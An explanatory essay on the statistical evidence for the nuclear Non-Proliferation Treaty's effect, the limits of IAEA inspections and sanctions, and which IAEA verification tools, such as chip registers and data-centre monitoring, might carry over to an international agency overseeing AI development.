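A selection effect can make an ineffective treaty look effective. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and that each of the other 20 has a 10% chance of pursuing them in any year. All 80 uninterested states join the treaty, along with five of the interested ones, and joining changes no state's behaviour. The average yearly chance of pursuing weapons is then 10% outside the treaty and about 0.6% inside it. Anyone who compared only those figures would conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by 94%.

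### Three kinds of member

In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler distinguishes three kinds of state that might join the treaty. One kind never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly, because membership brings access to civil technology and spares it other countries' disapproval.

Other states plan to seek nuclear weapons but join the treaty reluctantly, because allies press them to, because they want civil nuclear technology, or because they fear becoming outcasts. Once they are members, inspections and the threat of sanctions or attack hold them back.

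Some states join the treaty under one government, and later leaders who want the bomb regret that decision. These leaders may stay in the treaty because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to powerful rivals.

The treaty changes the outcome only for states that join reluctantly or later regret joining, and real cases are hard to classify. South Africa, which joined only after dismantling its bombs, does not fit neatly into any category. Iran joined under the Shah, and the government that took power in 1979 inherited his commitment to the treaty. Iran may be an example of a state that regretted joining, but it worked on weapons in secret without leaving the treaty.

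A dataset shows that a state joined the treaty, but not why. Governments that want weapons have good reason to pretend they don't, and a harmless government can attract suspicion. Richard Betts, a political scientist cited in CSIS's review of the debate, saw the treaty as an effect of states' restraint rather than the cause of it, and membership figures alone cannot disprove that view.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments decided for themselves whether to join, so the desire for weapons may have differed between members and non-members from the start. If membership had been assigned by lottery, that desire would have been about equally common in both groups. Comparing how many states in each group acquired weapons would then be nearly as good as rerunning history without the treaty and counting the nuclear-armed states.

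### Matching members with outsiders

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to approximate random assignment of NPT membership. For each country in each year from 1970 to 2000, they used its record of joining other treaties to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT. This estimate stood in for the country's prior willingness to join, which can't be observed directly.

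They then matched observations of members with observations of very similar states outside the treaty. For example, they might compare a member with an estimated 60% chance of ratifying to an outsider with about the same chance that was also similar in the other ways they measured. Matching tends to leave out states with no counterpart. In the earlier imaginary example, it would remove most of the 80 uninterested states, because no state like them stayed outside the treaty.

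Fuhrmann and Lupu then ran a regression on the matched sample. They estimated that a state's yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, as Bressler reports. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire weapons.

If these chances stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of pursuing weapons at some point in ten years would be:

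ten-year chance = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)¹⁰

That gives about 50% outside the treaty and 11% inside it. These figures only illustrate the size of the gap, because the risk changes as leaders, rivals and alliances change over a decade.

The yearly rates also cannot be the chance that a typical state starts a new programme. At 1.14% a year, 140 treaty members, about the number in 1990, would start 16 new programmes a decade. Miller counted only 15 in the whole world between 1954 and 2000. The matched sample probably contains unusually risky states. The rates may also include every year of a continuing programme, in which case one decision to start a ten-year programme would count ten times.

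Earlier research was less favourable to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of the link between the NPT and proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been so few weapons programmes that these studies were not independent tests, and small samples can easily hide a real effect. Still, the split suggests that the answer depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

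### Could a hidden difference explain the gap?

Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers have to judge which states had one and when. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states with an active programme at some time since 1968, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. Nine of them belonged to the NPT during at least part of their programme.

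To make this list, Kaplow had to add Libya, whose programme ran from 1970 to 2003, to an existing dataset. This added more than 30 country-years of weapons work, most of them while Libya was a treaty member. Researchers also disagree about dates. Kaplow's timeline places Yugoslavia's programme in the 1980s, although Tito ordered a weapon in 1974. With so few cases, changes like these can alter a study's conclusions.

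Secrecy could bias the results in either direction. Inspectors expose some programmes that might otherwise never have entered the data, which makes the treaty look less effective. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) describe the paradox that catching a violator looks like failure if success means having no violators. But members also have more reason than non-members to hide their weapons work, and if some were never caught, the treaty looks more effective than it is.

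Unmeasured intentions are a more serious problem. A government that wants nuclear weapons is more likely to pursue them and less likely to join the treaty, and matching can balance only the factors researchers measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model is an imperfect guide to what states wanted. A government may readily join treaties on trade or the environment and still want nuclear weapons.

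Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their result. According to Bressler, it would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of the effect. A weaker influence could still make the treaty look much more effective than it was.

States outside the treaty pursued nuclear weapons at 5.8 times the rate of states inside it. If membership had no effect and only states with a hidden desire for weapons ever pursued them, that desire would have to be about 5.8 times as common among the outsiders as among the members matched with them to explain the gap. For example, if 30% of the outsiders had it, only about 5% of the members could. The imbalance would have to be even larger if states without the desire sometimes pursued weapons too.

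Few unmeasured factors are likely to differ that much between treaty members and non-members after matching. The wish to keep the nuclear option open might differ that much, because it was an obvious reason not to join. India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed out of the treaty and built weapons.

Bressler concludes that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. He means that membership is so closely tied to other causes that researchers cannot isolate its effect. More data of the same kind would not help, because the governments in it would still have chosen whether to join.

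Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by finding something that pushed states into a treaty but had no other influence on the outcome. Bressler leaves open the possibility that someone will find such a factor for the NPT. Superpower pressure would not qualify, because a superpower that presses an ally to sign can also press it to stop weapons work.

Even so, he considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, and strong evidence if the hidden bias is limited. That seems fair. The estimate makes it less likely that the treaty had no effect, because selection alone could explain the gap only if matching had left a very large imbalance. It is much weaker evidence that membership cut the risk by as much as five-sixths, as the two rates imply if taken at face value.

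### When other members cheat

Kaplow instead studies whether members become more likely to seek weapons when other members seek them. Most of this analysis compares members with one another, so it does not depend on finding similar non-members.

The theory is that states forgo nuclear weapons on condition that others do the same. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to develop them. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too. Kaplow argues that each member needs a certain level of compliance from the others, and revises its expectations as violations come to light. A state may tolerate many violators if it is secure, but hardly any if it is threatened and could build a bomb.

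Kaplow tested whether the treaty's recent record of violations was related to members' pursuit of nuclear weapons, using roughly 5,000 country-years between 1968 and 2010. A state counted as a violator if it had a weapons programme, whether or not the IAEA's Board had found it in non-compliance. Kaplow measured the recent record as the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier. In the models, when this figure was higher by one, the odds that a member was pursuing weapons were roughly double.

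Among states that already resembled past violators, a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one was associated with an increase of about 25 percentage points in the chance of pursuing weapons. For most members, the same shift made little difference.

One weakness of Kaplow's measure is that it includes the state's own programme. A state that starts a programme therefore worsens the record that is supposed to explain its decision. Kaplow avoids this in a separate check that counts only violations outside the state's region, and the association remains statistically significant. That result also makes it less likely that states were simply arming against their neighbours.

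Governments at the time did not know about every programme historians have since identified. Kaplow allowed for this by assuming, for example, that states without a nuclear-armed ally were unaware of other countries' programmes for the first five years. The result held. But the models cannot rule out a common cause, since the tense 1970s and the calmer 1990s differed in much more than the treaty's record.

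Japan is the main historical case in the book chapter *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022). After China's first nuclear test in 1964, several secret Japanese commissions studied the nuclear option, some of them into the early 1970s. Officials warned the United States that more tests by India or other countries could lead Japan to seek its own weapons. Japan eventually decided that American protection served it better, and ratified the NPT in 1976. A Japanese defence study of 1994 and 1995 again rejected nuclear weapons, partly because they might cause the non-proliferation system to break down. The treaty was therefore part of Japan's reasoning, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the American alliance.

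Exposing a violator allows other governments to respond, but if Kaplow is right, it also shows wavering members that the treaty is working less well than they thought. A firm response could offset that effect by convincing them that cheating is not worthwhile.

### Inspections and the years since 2000

Many NPT members, like North Korea, missed the 18-month deadline for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so joining the treaty did not always mean accepting inspections. Only 55% of members had an agreement in force in 1995, according to Kaplow, rising to 87% by 2010. Saudi Arabia went 20 years without one. Many of the members in Fuhrmann and Lupu's period therefore had no comprehensive agreement in force, often because they had little nuclear material to inspect. The gap between 6.65% and 1.14% is an estimate of the effect of membership, and inspections may account for only part of it.

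Kaplow comes closer to testing the effect of inspections. Members were less likely to pursue weapons in years when a larger share of them had full safeguards, and more likely when a larger share had a small quantities protocol, which exempts states with little nuclear material from most checks. The treaty's recent record made a significant difference only once about a quarter of members had accepted full safeguards. This fits the theory, because a clean record reassures members only if inspectors are checking for violations.

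But these shares describe the whole membership, so Finland and Libya have the same value in 1985, however often inspectors visited either of them. The result cannot show that inspections on a state's own territory changed its behavior. Anything else that changed over the same years, such as the end of the Cold War, could explain part of the result. Kaplow found similar results after including the share of members with the Additional Protocol, but that share also describes the whole membership.

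No statistical study appears to separate the effect of a state's own inspections, or of its Additional Protocol, from the effect of belonging to the treaty. Peh and Park note that researchers have paid far less attention to the treaty's mechanisms than to its overall success. In their case study of detection in North Korea up to 2003, they argue that the treaty worked there because inspectors' evidence made UN action and the 1994 deal possible. That supports the value of detection, but North Korea still built the bomb, and one case cannot show how many other states inspections deterred.

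Evidence from after 2000 is also thin. In one comparison using data up to 2010, Kaplow found that members were about 10 percentage points less likely than outsiders to pursue weapons when the treaty's record was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. The second figure is hard to interpret because the record counts only members' programmes, so by definition it worsens when more members pursue weapons.

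Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching would be very difficult to repeat for recent years because almost every state still outside the treaty already has nuclear weapons, which leaves hardly any to compare with ordinary members. Researchers could instead compare states with and without the Additional Protocol. There are enough states in each group, but too few new weapons programmes. Only one programme on Kaplow's list, Syria's, began after the protocol became available in 1997. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, so the selection effect would return.

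The older results may not apply today. *Research*, Kaplow's online summary of his publications, describes a 2024 article in which he built statistical models on data from one period and tested how well they predicted proliferation in others. He concluded that the causes of proliferation had changed over time. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate comes from decades when many governments were still deciding whether to join the treaty, so it may be a poor guide to what a long-standing member such as Iran will do now.

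## Why the effect has been limited

Statistical studies have not separated the effect of inspections from that of treaty membership. There are too few individual cases to settle the matter either, but they show where the process broke down. The table below compares the cases on the four questions about detection, hidden sites, response and choice.

| Case | Could inspectors detect diversion at declared sites? | Did inspectors find hidden sites? | Did anyone respond? | Did the state choose differently? |
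|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | Suppliers had no right to inspect the reactor | The reactor was not hidden | Yes, mainly with stricter rules for later buyers | No |
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Not the main issue | American pressure came first | Yes, with American threats over fuel and defence | Yes |
| Iraq, to 1991 | Probably, for imported reactor fuel | No | Only after the Gulf War | No, war and UN inspectors ended the programme |
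| South Africa, to 1993 | No right to inspect the whole country before 1991 | No, the government disclosed its programme | Not needed | Yes, for its own reasons |
| Japan | Yes at reactors, only partly at plutonium plants | No sign of any | Yes, the operator cleaned out the Tokai fuel plant | No known weapons programme |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Yes | Partly, with American satellite images | The Board within a year, UN sanctions only in 2006 | It froze plutonium production for eight years, then built the bomb |
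| Libya, to 2003 | Yes, but the weapons work was elsewhere | No | Britain and the United States negotiated in secret | Yes |
| Iran, from 2002 | Yes, until June 2025 | Outsiders exposed the main plants | Yes, but slowly | For a few years at a time |
| Syria, from 2007 | No inspectors at the reactor | No, Israel found it | A finding in 2011, but no UN action | Only after a change of government |

Inspectors did best at declared sites. In these cases, routine inspections never exposed a hidden plant before someone else did. South Korea, Taiwan, South Africa and Libya all gave up their weapons programmes, but none did so mainly because of an IAEA finding.

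### Access and intelligence

There is some evidence that inspectors find more when they have wider legal rights, as we would expect if narrow rights were the main problem. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), an audit for the US Congress, reports that American and IAEA officials credited the reforms of the 1990s with revealing undisclosed work in Iran, South Korea and Egypt. At that time, 120 of the 189 NPT members had no Additional Protocol in force, the agreement that gives inspectors these wider rights. Many more members have one now.

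This explanation fits Iraq well before 1991 but not afterwards, when inspectors could go almost anywhere and still took more than four years to learn of the plan to use the reactor fuel. In North Korea, inspectors working under an old-style agreement disproved the government's account within months. Wider access is most useful when inspectors already have some idea where to look.

Governments with spy satellites and informants often have some idea of another state's violations, but they may keep it to themselves. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) explains that revealing a violation may also reveal how the government found out, and the violator can then hide its work better or arrest the informant. An inspection agency that keeps secrets well can ease this problem. The government passes on its information privately, inspectors visit the site, and the agency can then rely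 on evidence it collected itself.

Carnegie and Carson tested this idea with new data on intelligence disclosures and an analysis of all known proliferation cases. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows from their theory, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to that sharing, because the same period brought environmental sampling, the Additional Protocol and better commercial satellite images.

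The agency depends partly on intelligence from governments. Syria is the clearest example of what happens when a government does not share it, since inspectors first saw the reactor site after Israel had bombed it and Syria had levelled it. In North Korea, the inspectors' own samples raised suspicion before the United States shared its images.

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for both the agency and the government that shares it. One risk is false information, such as the forged documents about uranium from Niger. Another is that an inspected state will see inspectors as working for its enemies, as Iran now does.

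### Money and inspectors

The IAEA spent about $115 million on safeguards in 2004, or 38% of its budget, according to GAO. That year member states gave safeguards their first budget increase in 20 years beyond inflation and salaries. The United States paid more than a third of the total and provided about $27 million more in technical support. The agency's personnel rules also made it harder to recruit experts. It would not hire one expert in analysing environmental samples because he was over its retirement age, so the United States hired him as a consultant and lent him to the agency.

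The United States and China together now owe 45% of the agency's budget, or roughly $250 million, and both have often paid late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times. That implies a total budget of about $555 million. If safeguards still receive 38% of it, they cost about $210 million a year, which is close to the 2004 figure after inflation. But the workload has grown. Safeguards covered 923 facilities and other locations in 2004, and inspectors worked at more than 1,300 in 2024, according to the IAEA. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

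More money would help most in countries like Japan, where it could pay for more frequent inspections and better instruments. It would have made little difference in Syria in 2008 or Iran in 2026, where inspectors were ready to go but the governments would not let them in.

It is also hard to know how far extra funding would improve detection. GAO found in 2005 that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared activity, and in 2012 Roberts was still recommending clearer measures of performance. He also recommended firmer and more predictable enforcement by the Security Council, and thought extra resources would not be enough without it.

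### Promotion and policing

South Korea is a good test of whether the IAEA, which also promotes nuclear energy, goes easy on countries that use it. The country had one of the world's larger nuclear industries when it admitted in 2004 to secret experiments. Its scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's staff reported these violations to the Board, but the Board, which is made up of governments, chose not to find South Korea in non-compliance.

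Commercial interests have probably done more harm among exporting governments. West Germany sold Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants over American objections, and the United States itself sometimes softened its demands to win reactor contracts.

Brown and Kaplow found a link between fuel-cycle aid and weapons programmes, which supports the view that the IAEA's two tasks, promoting civilian nuclear technology and preventing its military use, work against each other. Miller's findings on power reactors suggest that the tasks can also support each other if the customer continues to need its suppliers. North Korea had little need of its suppliers, and it left the IAEA three days after the Board suspended most of the agency's aid to it.

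### Political control of findings and penalties

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, which refers it to the Security Council. Findlay examined the eight cases that the agency's staff had brought to the Board by 2015 and concluded that none had followed this procedure.

One reason is that the rules contain little about non-compliance. The Statute covers it in a single paragraph, the NPT does not mention it, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Findlay believes they prefer to leave it undefined because they know a precise rule might one day apply to them.

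The Board found six of the eight states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. It made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to report some uranium and experiments. The amount of material does not explain the difference, since Romania's violation involved only about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. Romania's new government had exposed the old regime's work and had little reason to resist a finding. South Korea was an American ally, and a finding would have embarrassed the government in office.

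In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, argues that Iran exploited these inconsistencies. He considered the South Korean and Egyptian cases less worrying than Iran's but still significant. Leniency towards them allowed Iran to complain of unequal treatment. He wanted the IAEA to clarify its technical and legal grounds for reporting violations.

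Findlay doubts that a better definition would help, because governments would argue about how to apply it in every borderline case. He wants the staff to report the facts and the Board to keep its discretion. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, adds a reason for leniency. Nuclear technology has civil uses, so a government that has been caught can stop its weapons work while denying that it ever had any. That makes backing down less damaging politically at home, and therefore more likely.

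A formal finding may make that kind of retreat harder. Iran suspended enrichment while the IAEA was still avoiding the word "non-compliance", and resumed it around the time of the referral to the Security Council. But other things had also changed by then, including Iran's president and the state of the talks. Pauly's argument also does not remove the risk that leniency will lead the next violator to expect the same treatment.

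Penalties are even less predictable than findings. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block them, and the delays have been long:

| State | First public exposure or Board finding | First Security Council sanctions over its nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran | August 2002 | December 2006 |
| Syria | September 2007 | None |

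China opposed penalties for North Korea in 1993, and Russia opposed action on Syria. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and also set aside its objections to Pakistan's weapons programme. Kaplow argues that governments deciding whether to punish a violator treat its membership of other treaties and organisations as evidence of its intentions. That could help explain the Board's patience with South Korea.

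Political obstruction delays penalties, but penalties often fail even when no country blocks them. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2025, UN sanctions returned under a procedure in the nuclear deal that no country could veto, but Iran still did not open its bombed sites to inspectors.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

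American sanctions have a poor record against weapons programmes already under way. They succeeded in three of the 22 cases in Miller's data, about 14%, according to a set of reviews of his book, published with his reply (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). But in an earlier paper, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that this figure leaves out most of the policy's success.

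Suppose 20 governments are considering a weapons programme, and 16 of them depend heavily on American trade, aid or protection. A credible threat of sanctions deters all 16. The other four have little to lose, so they go ahead, and the United States sanctions them without effect. The sanctions it imposed have a success rate of zero, even though the threat prevented 16 of the 20 programmes. Selection effects, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is, make sanctions look less effective in this case.

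The United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring them. Since then, Miller says, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme. South Korea and Taiwan started theirs before these laws, which may be why American pressure surprised them. Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which depended much less on the United States, pursued weapons anyway.

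Miller doubts that inspections and export controls achieve much without such threats. He points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT was already in force. But none of the four was a full member of the treaty when it started, which weakens this evidence. In Miller's own statistical model, treaty membership and dependence on the United States were both associated with lower odds of seeking weapons.

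The reviewers also point out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began its work in the same years as the sanctions laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. And the countries that would lose most from American sanctions were often ones the United States had promised to defend, so some of them may have felt no need for a bomb. Miller accepts that he has little direct evidence of what their leaders were thinking.

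### Two superpowers restraining their allies

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) give the Soviet Union a much larger role. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to ask why two enemies would cooperate to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons.

In a simplified example, a superpower gains 3 points when its ally gets the bomb, because its side becomes stronger, but loses 1 point because the ally becomes harder to control. It also loses 3 points if its rival's ally gets the bomb.

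| | Soviet Union restrains its ally | Soviet Union lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains its ally** | Both get 0 | United States −3, Soviet Union +2 |
| **United States lets its ally arm** | United States +2, Soviet Union −3 | Both get −1 |

Each superpower gets a higher payoff by letting its ally arm, whatever the other side does. But if both do so, each gets −1 instead of the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. Both would therefore prefer to restrain their allies, but each needs to know that the other is doing the same. Coe and Vaynman call this arrangement collusion because the superpowers agreed to it in private, at the expense of states that wanted the bomb.

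Enforcement also requires most states to comply willingly, out of a preference for a world with few nuclear states, because the superpowers could coerce a handful of countries but not 100. The theory therefore combines two familiar accounts of the NPT, as a fair exchange for most members and as a cartel against a few. Coe and Vaynman found support for it in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

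Historians have objected to parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping the bomb from West Germany. He notes that after West Germany joined the NPT, Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test. Miller disputes the theory's emphasis on trouble with nuclear-armed allies such as France, and thinks China's 1964 test did more to change American policy.

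A larger difficulty is that the model requires two superpowers, and the treaty is still in force 35 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Julia Macdonald asks in the same collection what will happen if the United States can no longer bear the burden alone, or if China does not want to cooperate as the Soviet Union did. For a time Russia and China helped by voting for sanctions on North Korea and Iran. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, described Russia and China as "spoilers" of sanctions they had once supported. The theory can fit this history if the 1990s and 2000s count as a period of looser cooperation among several powers, but Coe and Vaynman did not design their model for that.

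### Motives that inspectors cannot change

States usually want nuclear weapons because they fear an enemy, and inspectors cannot remove that threat. If fear is the main cause, states should seek weapons when threats grow and lose interest when those threats fade. Pakistan and South Africa both fit this pattern. Pakistan began its programme weeks after losing a war with India in December 1971, and South Africa gave up its bombs as the war on its border was ending.

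Taiwan and South Korea fit this pattern less well, because both stopped their weapons programmes despite having dangerous neighbours. However, American protection had reduced their need for a bomb, and they could not risk losing that protection. Iran fits least well. In 2003 it responded to the American overthrow of the government in neighbouring Iraq by halting its organised weapons work. A threat can make a bomb more attractive and also make it more dangerous to be caught building one.

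### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different steps of the same process, so several can be true at once. A government thinking about a secret programme faces an expected penalty of roughly:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of the punishment

Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of punishment after detection is 20%, and the punishment would do the government 100 units of harm. The expected penalty is then 10 units. Better access, intelligence and funding might raise the chance of detection to 90%, which would raise the expected penalty to 18. Raising the chance of punishment to 90% instead would raise it to 45. A government that fears for its survival will accept a higher expected penalty, so it takes a larger one to deter it. In the table of cases, detection was the weakest step in Iraq and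 Libya, and punishment was the weakest in Syria.

Some of the proposed remedies conflict. The more consistent reporting that Goldschmidt proposes would leave less room for the quiet retreat that Pauly recommends. Findlay wants the IAEA to publish its annual safeguards report and say more about individual states, while Carnegie and Carson's findings support secrecy. The agency could partly meet both aims by publishing its conclusions and protecting its sources, but outsiders could not then check some of the evidence.

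Miller's theory also differs from Coe and Vaynman's on who restrained the spread of nuclear weapons. If Miller is right, Russian and Chinese obstruction matters less, because American threats alone can hold back any state that depends on the United States. Iraq, Libya and Syria all bought Soviet weapons and still started nuclear programmes, which suggests that Moscow restrained other states less effectively than Washington did. But the Soviet Union pressed North Korea to join the NPT in 1985, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

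American influence may also be weakening. Bell (2023) and co-authors argue that the conditions that made American non-proliferation policy successful are in decline, so the United States will find deals harder to make and keep, and will have to offer more in return. A partner that no longer counts on American protection has less to lose from American sanctions and more reason to want its own nuclear weapons.

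## What inspectors could verify about AI development

Some AI executives and researchers want an international agency to inspect AI development as the IAEA inspects nuclear programmes. Nuclear inspectors have done best when they could count or weigh something at a place they already knew about. AI inspectors would also need something to measure, and methods of measuring it that a dishonest developer could not easily evade.

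### The proposal and its critics

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Later that month Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than human experts.

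Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or resources, such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict their use and require audits. The three thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could follow the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them binding.

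Critics replied within weeks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that the two technologies were too different. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, pointed out that governments act together only once they agree that a threat is real, and that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world. He also objected that AI is intangible and that private companies lead its development, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*

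The fullest defence of an "IAEA for AI" came from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper he posted online in 2025. He replied to critics that the main governments already saw advanced AI as a possible security threat, and that testing models would show how serious it was. He also argued that training a model takes expensive machines and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor centrifuges, even if the finished model is intangible. Belfield answered those who called the IAEA a failure by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. That is too generous, given how many hidden programmes inspectors missed. His point about machines and electricity is much stronger, and the case for an "IAEA for AI" largely depends on it.

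AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warned that comparing AI to nuclear technology inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found it useful even where the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is also informative.

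### Nuclear tools and their AI counterparts

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines whether each of 24 tools used by the IAEA could have an AI version. She takes no side on whether to create an agency for AI. The table below compares the main kinds of tool.

| Nuclear tool | Closest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Companies' reports on their models and compute | Yes, but largely unchecked |
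| Material accountancy | A register of advanced chips | No, though cloud companies keep partial records |
| Seals and cameras | Meters inside chips, and software that recognises AI training | No working meter; the software works if operators cooperate |
| Site visits | Outside reviewers inside AI companies | Yes, by invitation |
| Environmental sampling | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Early research only |
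| Satellite images | Images, heat and power readings from data centres | Yes, for finding large sites |

AI companies already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec rates the feasibility of wider voluntary reporting as medium, because it depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in September 2026. It reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and that 6% of its research compute in one July week had gone to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

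Outsiders can rarely check what companies say about their AI development. Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent way to verify them.

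Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works mainly because inspectors check declarations against other evidence. The easiest part to copy is the agency's database of public information, which collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission, so Krawec rates it highly feasible. But it would miss a lot. For example, a chart of its models that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased ones from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

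For accounting, Krawec suggests that data centre operators give inspectors a confidential list of all their chips, servers and networking equipment. She rates the feasibility of this as low for now, since no international body has the power to demand it. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari considers these records usable today, but they leave out companies that run their own data centres, and a customer can split a job between several providers.

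A meter inside a chip could do the job of a seal by counting the chip's calculations and revealing any tampering. Nobody has built a working meter. Some current chips have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four, so inspectors might wait five and a half to eight years.

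Software can already do part of a camera's job. Programs that analyse power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. This would still produce many false alarms if training were rare. If 10 of 1,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who disguises the work.

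The nearest thing to a site visit took place in 2026, when Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the company's internal data and interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing rivals how to speed up. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risks.

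The IAEA keeps many details secret too, but its inspectors work under a legal agreement, while METR depended on an invitation. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also announced that it will let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

Environmental sampling is the hardest safeguards tool to replace for AI. Training leaves nothing like the uranium particles that revealed Iran's work at Kalaye Electric, and an operator can erase the computer's logs. The closest idea is a cryptographic proof that a particular training run produced a particular model. Ansari counts this among the least developed methods. Such a proof would let inspectors test a declared history, as plutonium isotopes let them test North Korea's, but it would not help them find an undeclared model.

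Large data centres are much easier to find from above, because they need big buildings and heavy power connections and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, with a heat image or an electricity meter. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

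### Chips as the thing to count

Advanced AI chips are the best available counterpart to fissile material. Few companies can make them. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in producing AI chips are done by only one to three companies. Roughly 1 in 400,000 chips matters for training the most advanced models, by an estimate he co-wrote.

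Belfield proposes a register that tracks each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. He thinks it could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would visit data centres at random and check that the chips were there.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the answer arrives within that time, the chip must be less than 150 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A late answer is less informative, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

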